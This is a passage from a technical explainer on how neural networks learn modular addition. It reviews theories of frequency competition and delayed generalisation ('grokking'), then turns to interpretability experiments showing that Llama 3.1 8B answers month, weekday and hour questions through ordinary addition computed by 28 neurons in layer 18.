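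To test the prediction, they trained a network with 18 neurons at p = 20, using a template made of three waves. The losses below follow from their formula:

| Frequency learned | Strength in the template | Predicted loss before | Predicted loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.56 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.56 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0 |

The network learned the frequencies in this order, and its output changed as a simulation of the two-step method predicted. The neurons formed groups by frequency, and neurons within each group had different phases. The waiting times also depend strongly on the template. For dormant neurons of a given size, the lower bound on the wait is inversely proportional to the cube of the frequency's strength, so halving the strength multiplies the bound by eight.

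A one-hot template contains every frequency equally, so this theory doesn't predict the order in which a network learns frequencies in the standard task. Only the random initial weights can favor some frequencies over others, through the competition inside each neuron. The p = 20 experiment therefore supports the general mechanism but does not show that an ordinary modular addition network learns its frequencies in a predictable sequence.

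The evidence that the two-step method agrees with gradient flow is also partly empirical. Kunin and colleagues prove that the two converge as the initial weights shrink to zero for a simpler class of linear networks, but the question remains open for modular addition. They also note that loss curves often show no visible steps in practice, and that their method covers only two-layer networks.

### Other groups and longer sequences

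XOR and modular addition are both commutative, so each eigenvector evolves separately. Composing permutations is not, but much of the argument carries over. The leading term for a squaring neuron on any finite group is a multiple of

Σ_{a,b} u(a) v(b) w(ab),

apart from the averages. It splits into one part per irreducible representation ρ, and each part is a multiple of tr(W_ρ U_ρ V_ρ), where the three matrices are the Fourier transforms of w, u and v. For modular addition these are single complex numbers, which is why an amplitude and a phase describe them completely. For the standard representation of S₅ they are 4 × 4 matrices. Training then has to align whole matrices, and the entries within one representation influence one another even though different representations remain separate at first.

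Kunin and colleagues left this case to future work in 2025, citing the higher-dimensional representations as the main difficulty. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* has since extended the theory to other groups. *Sequential Group Composition* applies the one-at-a-time analysis to products of several group elements. It proves that two-layer networks learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group. The width these networks need grows exponentially with sequence length. A recurrent network avoids this exponential growth by combining the elements one after another.

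### Relaxing the assumptions

The equations for amplitudes and phases assume small initial weights, training on all pairs, squaring neurons and an optimiser that does not rescale its steps. Experiments have relaxed each assumption, though mostly to see whether waves still appear and not whether the predicted frequency wins:

| Assumption | Experiment without it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small initial weights | Wang and colleagues varied the typical starting weight from 0.0005 to 0.47 | smaller weights shortened training when weight decay was suitable |
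| All pairs in training | He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs | a main frequency emerged in each neuron, at first with noise at others |
| Squaring neurons | He and colleagues gave ReLU neurons one frequency each at the start | phases aligned, but some strength leaked into multiples of the frequency |
| No adaptive optimiser | Wang and colleagues used Adam and AdamW | similar results, with about 1,000 times more weight decay for AdamW |

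Leakage in a ReLU neuron that started with frequency 1 appeared as small values at frequencies 3 and 5 in the input weights and at 2 and 3 in the output weights. He et al. prove that the push towards the r-th multiple of the starting frequency falls off as 1/r². Their theorem, as printed, restricts the output weights to odd multiples, which contradicts the value observed at frequency 2. A direct calculation supports the experiment. The gradient for the output weights is proportional to |cos(ωc/2 + φ)|, which contains every multiple of the frequency, while the gradient for the input weights contains only odd multiples.

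ReLU also changes how fast neurons grow. The output of a squaring neuron is proportional to the cube of its weights, which produces the finite-time divergence. The output of a ReLU neuron is proportional to the square of its weights, so an aligned neuron with one frequency grows exponentially, and a 10% lead over another neuron stays at 10%. This difference helps explain why training with squaring is unstable, which He and colleagues suggest addressing with normalised gradient descent. Neurons stay more balanced with ReLU, but the competition between frequencies inside each neuron must then come from the way ReLU mixes them, which the separated equations omit. A ReLU neuron does not always end up with one frequency, since Memana's single ReLU neuron can stop with all frequencies equally strong.

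The theory has a similar gap for adaptive optimisers. Adam and AdamW divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which removes much of the advantage that a large amplitude has under gradient flow, so the formula β₀/(1 − 2pβ₀t) cannot hold. Yet He and colleagues trained their main network with AdamW, Nanda and colleagues used it to train their transformer, and both networks ended with clear waves.

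## Why correct answers on unseen pairs come late

The equations for frequency competition describe training on the whole addition table, so they cannot explain grokking, which appears only when some pairs are withheld. Theories of grokking differ on what happens during the thousands of steps between fitting the training pairs and correctly answering the withheld ones. Researchers have tested several of these theories by changing one part of the training setup, such as the size of the initial weights, the rank of a matrix or the strength of weight decay.

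### Earlier explanations

By 2024, researchers had proposed at least half a dozen explanations for the delay. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the difficulty of finding good features, instabilities of adaptive optimisers, the size of the weights and the shape of the loss, among others.

One influential idea is that the network learns two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. The memorising circuit forms quickly but needs large weights because it stores each training pair separately. The generalising circuit takes longer to form, but produces equally large logits with smaller weights. Because weight decay penalises large weights, it gradually shifts the network from the first circuit to the second. This fits what Nanda and colleagues saw in their transformer, where the waves formed before accuracy rose and the memorised part faded afterwards.

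The other main proposal is that the network's features are fixed at first and start to change later. To make this precise, theorists use the neural tangent kernel. Write f_i for one output of the network on one training example, and ∇f_i for the list of its derivatives with respect to all the weights. The kernel is the matrix

K_ij = ∇f_i · ∇f_j.

Suppose the loss is half the squared error, and we take one small step of size η to correct output j. Output i then changes by ηK_ij(y_j − f_j), where y_j is the target for output j. The kernel therefore determines how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. If the kernel stays constant during training, the network behaves like a linear model whose features come from the random initial weights. Theorists call this the lazy or kernel regime. In the rich regime, the kernel changes, which means the network is learning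 new features.

Mohamadi and colleagues proved that models with fixed features learn modular addition poorly. Because one-hot inputs encode no relationship between numbers, a kernel fixed before training learns the real addition table no better than any scrambled version of it. In the squared-error version of their theorem, the expected error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero, unless training covers some constant fraction of all possible examples. By contrast, two-layer squaring networks that fit the training pairs with small weights can generalise from a fraction that shrinks roughly as p^(−1/3), where p is the modulus.

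The theorem doesn't give the value of the constant, so it cannot establish that 30% or 50% of the pairs is too few for a fixed kernel. The experiments in the same paper give more direct evidence, because the kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training pairs, and then it changed sharply. When Mohamadi and colleagues made the initial weights smaller, which speeds up feature learning, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank and finally disappeared. This result supports the explanation that the network shifts from fixed to changing features, but it supports explanations based on weight size equally well, since smaller initial weights affect both weight size and feature learning.

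### The error that weight decay leaves behind

None of this explains why features keep changing once every training answer is correct. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that weight decay leaves a small error, which keeps the features changing.

Their theory assumes squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. An output of 0.9 for the correct answer then counts as correct but still leaves an error. The network is a two-layer ReLU network without constant offsets, so doubling all the weights multiplies every output by four. If weight decay shrinks the weights at rate λ, it therefore shrinks the outputs at rate 2λ. (This λ is the normalised decay: the coefficient set in the optimiser, divided by the constant that multiplies the squared error in the loss.)

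Now take an eigenvector of the kernel, which is a pattern across all the training outputs. Its eigenvalue Λ, the kernel strength, says how fast training corrects errors in that pattern. Let y be the size of the pattern in the targets and r the part that the network has not yet produced. Then

dr/dt = −Λr + 2λ(y − r).

The first term is training correcting the error, and the second is weight decay shrinking what the network has already produced. They balance at

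r/y = 2λ/(Λ + 2λ).

The remaining error is 50% of the target at Λ = 2λ, 10% at Λ = 18λ and 2% at Λ = 98λ. This error is largest in the patterns that the current features represent poorly. In modular addition, the relevant patterns are products of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency, and a network that has only memorised its training pairs represents these weakly.

The error also changes the kernel. For one pattern, Pracher and colleagues approximate this as

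dΛ/dt = ar − 2λΛ,

where a measures how much correcting the error strengthens the kernel in the same direction. A toy network with two weights shows where such a term comes from. If the output is f = uv, the kernel is Λ = u² + v². Raising the output towards a positive target enlarges both u and v, so Λ grows too. Working out the derivative gives a = 4f, which is positive as soon as the output has the right sign. In the full network, however, a > 0 is an assumption, as is treating a as constant while the features grow. The approximation also neglects interactions between patterns.

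If the error settles much faster than the kernel changes, r can be replaced by its balance value:

dΛ/dt = 2λ [ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ].

When λ is small compared with Λ, the bracket hardly depends on it, and the factor 2λ in front sets the speed. Measured in training steps, the time for the features to grow is proportional to

decay time = 1/(learning rate × weight decay).

Doubling either the learning rate or the weight decay should therefore halve the delay. Without weight decay, the error in any pattern with Λ > 0 would fall to zero and the features would stop changing.

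The theory also includes an explanation for why the final rise is sudden, which Nanda had called unexplained. The kernel strength grows smoothly, and the margin of each unseen pair can too, but a pair counts as correct only once its margin is positive. If many margins become positive at similar kernel strengths, accuracy jumps without any jump in the underlying features.

The kernel strength levels off at √(λ² + ay) − λ, which falls as the weight decay λ increases. Above some value of λ, the strength never becomes large enough for the network to answer unseen pairs correctly, and with still more decay the network cannot fit its training pairs either. As λ approaches the first limit from below, the delay before correct answers on unseen pairs grows without bound, but only logarithmically.

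### Tests modulo 97 and modulo 23

Pracher and colleagues first looked for feature change in a network with 256 ReLU neurons, trained on half of the pairs modulo 97. They counted (a, b) and (b, a) as one pair, so the network couldn't answer an unseen pair by recalling its mirror image. They averaged the kernel over examples with the same label to get a 97 × 97 matrix. Between updates 3,000 and 20,000, periodic stripes in this matrix became clearer and its leading eigenvectors turned into waves, although training accuracy was already at its maximum for much of that time. This measurement on one network shows that features changed late, but it doesn't identify the cause.

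They then intervened on the kernel in an experiment with 40 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair started with the same weights and training set. For the first 3,000 of 30,000 updates, one of them had an extra penalty that pulled its label kernel towards that of a deeper network trained earlier on the same task. After that, both trained in the same way. On average, the networks given the temporary penalty reached 50% accuracy on unseen input pairs after 13,528 updates, compared with 20,200 for the others.

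Better features early in training therefore make accuracy on unseen pairs rise sooner, even though the rise comes long after the penalty is removed. But the penalty also gives the network information from an already trained network about which labels resemble one another. The experiment does not test whether error left by weight decay builds those features in ordinary training.

The timing prediction got a much larger test. Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 two-layer networks on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 levels of weight decay. Each network trained on 368 of the 529 pairs for 24,000 updates. Four runs illustrate the possible outcomes:

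| Learning rate | Weight decay | Decay time in updates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.000033 | about 34,900 | fits the training pairs only |
| 2.36 | 0.00012 | about 3,600 | reaches 90% on unseen pairs at update 8,300 |
| 1.43 | 0.0012 | about 560 | peaks at 95% on the training pairs, ends at 20% |
| 28.7 | 0.00019 | about 180 | never fits the training pairs |

In the first run, the decay time was longer than training. In the runs that eventually generalised, accuracy on unseen pairs began to rise after a time roughly proportional to the decay time, as predicted.

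The theory also gives a curve for the boundary between memorising and generalising runs. Its match to the observed boundary is weaker evidence, because Pracher and colleagues chose the curve's parameters to fit that boundary and did not measure them in the networks. The fitted kernel strengths at the beginning and end of the delay differ by only 0.03%, and the fit also multiplies the predicted time by 25. Pracher and colleagues treat these numbers as effective parameters, not as measurements of how much the kernel grew. The fit supports the theory's account of how the delay depends on learning rate and weight decay, but not the size of the feature change behind the delay.

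A second grid of 1,890 one-block transformers, also trained on arithmetic modulo 23, showed the same pattern. The runs that generalised reached 80% accuracy on unseen pairs after a median of 0.92 decay times. The derivation assumes that scaling the weights scales the outputs in a fixed way. Attention and normalisation break that assumption, so the timing also holds in networks that the derivation doesn't cover.

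### The same timing with fixed features

The main objection is that this timing also occurs in models that learn no features. Pracher and colleagues themselves acknowledge this, citing Xu and colleagues' (2026) proof for ridge regression and Kim's (2026) derivation for linear models.

Ridge regression fits a linear model with a penalty on the squared weights. If the model has more weights than training examples, some combinations of weights have no effect on any training prediction, but their random starting values still distort predictions for unseen inputs. The training error has zero gradient along these combinations, so only weight decay shrinks them, to 5% of their starting size after three decay times. The model therefore fits its training examples quickly and predicts the others correctly much later, even though its features never change. The delay is proportional to 1/(learning rate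 × weight decay).

The two grids therefore cannot distinguish the theory from slow forgetting of the initial weights. The evidence for feature learning has to come from the kernel measurements, the early penalty and Mohamadi and colleagues' theorem. The theorem helps least with the grids, whose networks trained on 70% of all pairs. Without a value for its constant, it doesn't rule out a fixed kernel that generalises from that much data. The grids do show that weight decay sets the timescale of the delay in these networks, whatever it does to the features.

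### Whether falling rank causes the improvement

Weight decay pushes weight matrices towards low rank, and a network that uses a few waves has low-rank matrices. This pressure may be another cause of the late generalisation. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reproduced grokking in a transformer on modular addition and in a 12-layer network on images of digits, and found no low-rank solution without weight decay. It suggests that the network first memorises, and that the pressure towards low rank then pushes it to generalise.

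Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested this by checking the order of events and then imposing low rank. They used the effective rank, which depends on how evenly the singular values are spread. A matrix with k equal nonzero singular values has effective rank k, and directions with very small singular values add almost nothing to it.

Mehendale and Chopra trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the pairs modulo 97. The 29 networks that generalised had all memorised their training pairs within 250 steps. The onset, defined as the step where accuracy on unseen pairs reaches 95%, came between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of W_in, the matrix feeding the neurons, fell most steeply about 900 steps after the onset, whether the onset was early or late. Networks that memorised but never generalised lost 15% to 23% of this rank after step 4,000,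 compared with about 60% in the networks that generalised.

These dates mark the steepest part of the fall in rank. The fall typically began about 1,900 steps before the onset, when accuracy on unseen pairs was already rising. The two changes therefore overlap in the transformer, and we can't rule out from their order alone that falling rank helps complete the rise in accuracy.

To test cause, Mehendale and Chopra wrote a weight matrix as a product AB and limited the inner dimension, so that its rank could never exceed the limit. Writing a matrix as a product changes training even without a limit, so they compared each limited network with a control whose product could have full rank. They trained five networks for each setting:

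| Rank limit | W_in: networks that generalised | W_in: mean onset | Embedding: networks that generalised | Embedding: mean onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | none |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | none |

The finished networks need about 13 directions in W_in and 8 in the embedding, and most of these limits allow that many. If low rank caused the improvement, the limits should have made it happen earlier or more reliably. Instead, 15 of the 20 networks with a limited embedding failed to generalise. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that low rank is a sign of grokking and not its cause.

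Four out of five networks generalised when the embedding's rank was limited to 24, but only one did with the looser limit of 32, so something other than rank must also matter, perhaps chance with so few networks. Training also stopped at 25,000 steps, not long after the control's average onset of 18,050, so some of the networks that failed might have generalised with more training. The experiment is good evidence that imposing low rank from the start does not help, but weaker evidence that limiting the embedding's rank prevents generalisation.

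A limit imposed from the start also doesn't show whether rank has to fall during training before a network can generalise. In at least one design, the network generalised before its rank fell. Mehendale and Chopra trained 128 squaring neurons with squared error, as Gromov had done. When the network began to generalise, around step 12,600, the effective rank of its first layer was about 116 out of 128, slightly higher than in the random initial weights. The rank began to fall only around step 19,000.

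In the same network, keeping the outputs within 10% of their original values took 122 directions both before and after the onset. The number needed to preserve 99% of its accuracy fell from 110 to 65, but this drop is misleading as a sign of simplification. It happened because the margin grew more than fourfold, so that deleting directions no longer flipped the answers. In the transformer, the number of directions needed to preserve the outputs did fall, from between 27 and 53 per matrix to between 8 and 13. For three of the four matrices, this change was half complete some 740 to 960 steps before the onset. Restricted loss had completed half of its fall about 1,000 steps earlier still, so the waves were well developed before the surplus directions disappeared.

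Other evidence, however, suggests that reducing the rank of the attention matrices can make correct answers on unseen pairs come sooner. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026), a preliminary draft, studies transformers that normalise the vectors used to compute attention. Ordinary weight decay multiplies all singular values by the same factor, so a 10% decay turns 10, 1 and 0.1 into 9, 0.9 and 0.09. Normalisation cancels this change. Li instead subtracted a roughly constant amount from each singular value, which removes the weak directions first. With training on 40% of the pairs modulo 97, the effective rank of the attention matrices fell from about 35 to 3 within 500 steps, and accuracy on unseen pairs passed 95% within 3,000 steps. With ordinary decay, accuracy was still below 50%.

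Here low rank came before generalisation and accompanied a large speed-up. The results do not directly contradict each other, because Li penalised rank gradually in a network where ordinary decay has little effect on attention, while Mehendale and Chopra fixed a limit in advance. Li's experiments had no control that changed the attention matrices by the same amount without lowering their rank, and Li states that they do not establish a causal link. Mehendale and Chopra also tried a gradual penalty on the first layer of their squaring network, which delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200. Pressure towards low rank can evidently help or hinder, depending on the network.

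### Learning while the training loss stays flat

In Pracher and colleagues' theory, a network keeps learning because some error remains after it has fitted the training pairs. Some loss also remains with cross-entropy, because a training pair counts as correct once its margin is positive, but its loss stays above zero as long as the network gives the correct answer a probability below 1. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) asked whether a network could go from failing on unseen pairs to answering them correctly while its training loss stayed nearly constant above zero.

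They trained 20 networks with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 31, each with new initial weights and a new random 80% of the pairs. Before these runs, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout that period, all 20 networks answered every training pair correctly. The training loss stayed near 1.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% for the correct answer, and within each run its highest value was at most 7.81% above its lowest. Over the same updates, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%.

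The features also changed. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that the share of variation in the hidden neurons that depends only on the sum a + b rose from about 2% to about 12%, mostly because other activity shrank. The part that depends on the sum grew by about a quarter, while the total variation fell to a fifth of its initial value. This resembles the cleanup phase in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

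They also fitted new output weights to the hidden neurons by ridge regression, using only the training pairs, and never put these weights into the network. The fitted weights gave 90% accuracy on unseen pairs by update 6,500. The network's own output weights reached that accuracy between updates 9,631 and 11,665. For a few thousand updates, the hidden layer therefore contained enough information to answer most unseen pairs, but the network's output weights did not use it well.

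This result needed an unusual optimiser. For the hidden weights, it takes the singular value decomposition of the gradient, makes all the nonzero singular values equal, and scales the step to a fixed length. The weights therefore move as far in directions with small singular values as in those with large ones. This update resembles Muon, an optimiser for hidden layers, but has no momentum. The output weights take an ordinary gradient step, also scaled to a fixed length. Because the steps never shrink, the weights can keep moving however small the gradient is. Weight decay on the output layer limits the size of its weights, which keeps the loss from falling towards zero.

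A fixed step length alone isn't enough to make networks generalise while the training loss stays flat. In networks with three to five hidden layers, 117 of 120 runs met a similar criterion, set in advance, on a stretch where the smoothed loss varied by no more than 3%. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan replaced the hidden updates with ordinary gradients scaled to a fixed length, no run met the criterion. Those networks still generalised, but their training loss fell as they did so.

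The effect is also sensitive to other settings. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose the main configuration after a search that used accuracy on unseen pairs, and all 30 single-layer runs at p = 47, 61 and 101 failed the same criterion. A transformer at p = 113 needed an extra factor on its logits that decreased slowly during training. All ten runs with this decreasing factor passed, compared with none of nine when it was held fixed. In the ten passing runs, the training loss rose by a median of 33% while accuracy on unseen pairs improved.

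A stricter test, registered in advance for p = 23, tracked the smoothed loss over a window ending when accuracy on unseen pairs reached 90%. To pass, a run's loss could never fall more than 0.5% below its highest value so far, and it had to end no lower than at the start of the window. Ten of 20 runs passed, but the plan required 18. A second registered test applied the same limits only until accuracy reached 50%, and all 20 new runs passed. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that flat loss and late generalisation can occur together, but their proofs cover only specially constructed initial weights. For p = 101, their first theorem requires at least 515,302 neurons, and neither theorem shows that training from random weights reaches the constructed starting region.

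The experiments show that a network can keep learning while its training loss stays constant. They do not show that grokking usually happens this way, or identify what causes the delay with a standard optimiser.

### Three stages in a two-layer network

He and colleagues describe the whole course of training as a changing balance between weight decay and reducing the loss. They use their main network for p = 23 as an example, this time trained on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.

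| Stage | Approximate steps | Main force | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 2,200 | loss | weights grow quickly, and training accuracy reaches 100% |
| First generalisation stage | 2,200 to 10,000 | loss and weight decay | weights still grow, other frequencies fade, and test loss falls sharply |
| Second generalisation stage | after 10,000 | weight decay | weights shrink, and test accuracy slowly approaches 100% |

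During memorisation, one frequency already begins to dominate in each neuron, much as it does in training on the full table. But the missing pairs disturb the competition between frequencies and leave smaller waves at the others. He et al. call this a perturbed Fourier solution. In their account, weight decay then removes the smaller waves while the dominant one continues to grow.

Accuracy on the test pairs is already around 70% at the end of the first stage, but this comes from symmetry rather than early generalisation. The network uses the same weights for both inputs, so it gives (a, b) and (b, a) identical logits. With 75% of the pairs in training, about 72% of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set, and the network gets only those right.

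Mirror images also affect the order of memorisation. After about 1,000 steps, the network had learned the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set. Its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero, which is worse than guessing, and it learned those pairs later.

In both He and colleagues' account and Nanda and colleagues' phases, the waves form before the delay ends. The weights grow in He and colleagues' first generalisation stage, but they shrank while the waves formed in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Shrinking weights are therefore not a reliable sign that a network is beginning to generalise.

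He and colleagues inferred the main force in each stage from the loss, the phases, the concentration of frequencies and the size of the weights in one training run. They did not switch off weight decay at the start of a stage or change its strength to see which events then came earlier or later. The claim that weight decay alone drives the last stage is plausible, because the training loss is almost zero by then and the weights are shrinking, but it is still an interpretation of the curves.

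### Changing the strength of weight decay

Mehendale and Chopra did vary weight decay over a wide range in their squaring network, once with squared error and once with cross-entropy:

| Loss | Weight decay | Decay time in steps | Mean onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | infinite | 12,700 |
| Squared error | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 12,700 |
| Squared error | 0.01 | 100,000 | 12,700 |
| Squared error | 0.1 | 10,000 | 13,400 |
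| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.03 | 3,333 | 4,500 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,300 |

With cross-entropy, stronger weight decay makes the onset earlier, as theories based on weight decay predict. Ten times as much decay makes it about 4.4 times earlier, less than the tenfold change that simple inverse scaling would give. At a decay of 0.3, the weights shrank almost to zero and the network never did better than guessing.

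With squared error, weight decay makes almost no difference to when the network generalises. The network generalises at the same step without it as with it. At a decay of 0.01, generalisation comes after about an eighth of one decay time, before the decay can have had much effect. Gromov had already seen delayed generalisation without weight decay in a similar network. Weight decay is therefore not a general cause of grokking, although it sets the length of the delay in other networks, and Nanda and colleagues' transformer never generalised without it.

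The squared-error result does not refute Pracher and colleagues' equations, which they derived for ReLU networks and an optimiser that adds the decay term to the gradient. Mehendale and Chopra used squaring neurons and AdamW. Their network also began to improve on unseen pairs before it had quite finished memorising. At step 8,000 it answered 97.8% of the training pairs correctly and fewer than 5% of the others. Error from this unfinished fitting could have driven feature learning, as error left by weight decay does in the theory. If so, the common cause would be the remaining error, not the decay. Testing that would require removing the remaining error while keeping weight decay, which none of these experiments did.

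## Modular arithmetic inside pretrained language models

Nearly every network discussed so far learned only one small task. A pretrained language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and sums are a tiny part of that text. It has no fixed modulus, and numbers appear as words as well as digits. Since 2024, researchers have found waves in such models too. But Llama 3.1 8B, which they have studied closely, uses these waves for ordinary addition, even to answer questions about months, which repeat every 12.

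### Waves in ordinary addition

Language models have no modulus to set a fixed range for counting a wave's turns, so researchers describe each wave by its period T, the distance after which it repeats. The number n has the angle 2πn/T, so the wave's angular frequency is ω = 2π/T. In a network trained modulo p, a wave that makes k turns over the range from 0 to p has period p/k.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, examined two open models, GPT-J with 6 billion weights and Phi-2 with 2.7 billion. The models could not add without worked examples, so each prompt contained four. Over the last 15 layers, a few waves dominated the outputs of the attention heads and neurons. In Phi-2, these waves had periods of around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Waves with exactly these periods all repeat every ten numbers, so together they encode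 only the last digit. Zhou and colleagues could not inspect closed models, but suggested that these models also use waves because they made similar errors. Similar errors are much weaker evidence, because different calculations can fail on the same sums.

A circle of period 10 puts 4, 14 and 24 at the same point. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that language models represent numbers on a helix, which also extends in the direction of increasing numbers, so 4 and 14 have the same angle but different heights. In their account, neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine the helices of a and b into a helix for a + b. Neurons in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads then turn this helix into logits. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for a + b fitted the model's internal state better than a general linear summary with 27 dimensions.

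Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models they studied use the clock algorithm, mainly because each computes a helix for a + b. But this doesn't show how the neurons compute the helix, since a pizza network also produces cos ω(a+b) and sin ω(a+b), with an amplitude that depends on a − b. Distinguishing the two algorithms requires measuring that dependence.

### Questions about months, weekdays and hours

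*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work by Engels and colleagues had shown that language models arrange months and weekdays in circles. This suggests that the model could answer by rotating six twelfths of a turn from August, as a small network trained modulo 12 might do.

The pattern of errors already speaks against this:

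| Task | Questions | Accuracy | Accuracy if the sum stays within one cycle | Accuracy if it goes beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Addition of numbers up to 100 | 10,000 | 97.2% | | |

Questions about months are much harder for Llama when the answer passes the end of the year. If the model added months by moving around a circle, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January. Llama also does badly when asked directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24.

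### Locating the addition in layer 18

Llama has 32 layers, numbered from 0. In each layer, attention heads and then a block of neurons add their outputs to the model's state, which is a list of 4,096 numbers at every token. Feucht and colleagues looked for where the calculation happens by patching, which means copying part of the state from one question into another and observing how the answer changes.

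The first experiments copied the final token's whole state at layer 15 from one prompt into another, such as from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday". If the copied state carries the offset, the model should answer Saturday, two days after Thursday. Swaps of this kind produced the predicted answer 81% of the time, so the offset had reached the final token by layer 15. The complete answer appeared there at around layer 18.

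A whole state contains too much to separate the month from the offset, so they next searched for a few directions that carry one quantity. If h is the state in the original question and h′ the state in the other, the patch is

h → h + QQᵀ(h′ − h).

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, at most 8 or 16 depending on the task. The patch replaces the part of h along these directions and leaves the rest of h unchanged. An optimiser adjusts Q, but not the model, until the answers change as predicted. For example, moving only the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

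The table gives the success rates on pairs of questions that the optimiser had not seen:

| Task | Month, day, hour or first number, before the neurons of layer 18 | Offset or second number, before them | Result, after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The success rate for swapping the month falls by about 80 percentage points just after the neurons of layer 18, while swaps of the result begin to work. These neurons therefore appear to combine the two inputs. Feucht and colleagues searched separately for each of the four tasks and found the same place each time. In ordinary addition, the inputs are harder to separate even before layer 18, which suggests that the model has already begun to mix them.

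Feucht and colleagues could read a circle of months from the model's state at the word "August" in many layers. At the final token, they could already change the answer at layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

### Moving sums between tasks

If Llama answers the August question by computing 8 + 6, its state at layer 18 should contain 14. Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching between month questions and plain addition problems.

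Researchers copied a model's internal result for "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, where 14 should produce February. Patches from addition gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three cyclic tasks. For months, the patched model gave the predicted answer about as often as the unpatched model answers correctly.

The opposite patch, from months into addition, is more revealing because it shows whether the model added modulo 12. Three and fifteen both correspond to March, so a model that had added modulo 12 would give the same number for both. Llama gave different numbers. In over 60% of cases it gave the predicted sum, sometimes with 100 added, and it never answered with a month. The extra 100 is consistent with the circles that Feucht and colleagues found, which have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have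 the same angle on every circle.

Patching also showed that in many of its errors, Llama adds correctly but fails to convert the sum into a month. For example, it fails on "twenty months after October", but copying its result into an addition prompt can reveal the correct sum, 30, which corresponds to June. The sum was correct in 63% of these patches for months questions that the model got wrong.

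Weekdays fit this account less well. Patching from weekdays into addition gave sums that were four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In another experiment, treating Saturday as 0 gave the best results. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, so the two numberings are compatible if only the last digit matters. Feucht and colleagues do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

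### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the circles, Feucht and colleagues trained linear readouts on addition prompts to predict cos(2π(a+b)/T) and sin(2π(a+b)/T) from the model's state. They then applied the same readouts to the other tasks, where the sums again lay on circles of periods such as 2, 5 and 10. These are the sums for the August question, with each entry giving the remainder after division by the period:

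| | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August (8) | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Six | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

The number 4, which would mean April, has the same angle as 14 at the first three periods, but at period 20 the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle.

Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output points largely along the directions that carry the sum, using a threshold they chose by eye. They found only 28 for addition, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Each has one main period, and neurons with the same period write to the same circle. All but one of the neurons they found for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

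Llama's neurons also differ from the ReLU and squaring neurons of the small networks, because they multiply. Each neuron has two lists of input weights, g and u, and its activation is

SiLU(g · h) × (u · h),

where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. For the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly the starting hour with one list and mainly the offset with the other. Such a neuron can form a product of a wave in a and a wave in b directly, whereas a small ReLU network needs many neurons with different phases. In ordinary addition, however, all 28 neurons read both numbers with both lists.

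Ablation shows how much the model relies on them. The rows for months, weekdays and hours cover offsets of up to one cycle:

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 left in layer 18 | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

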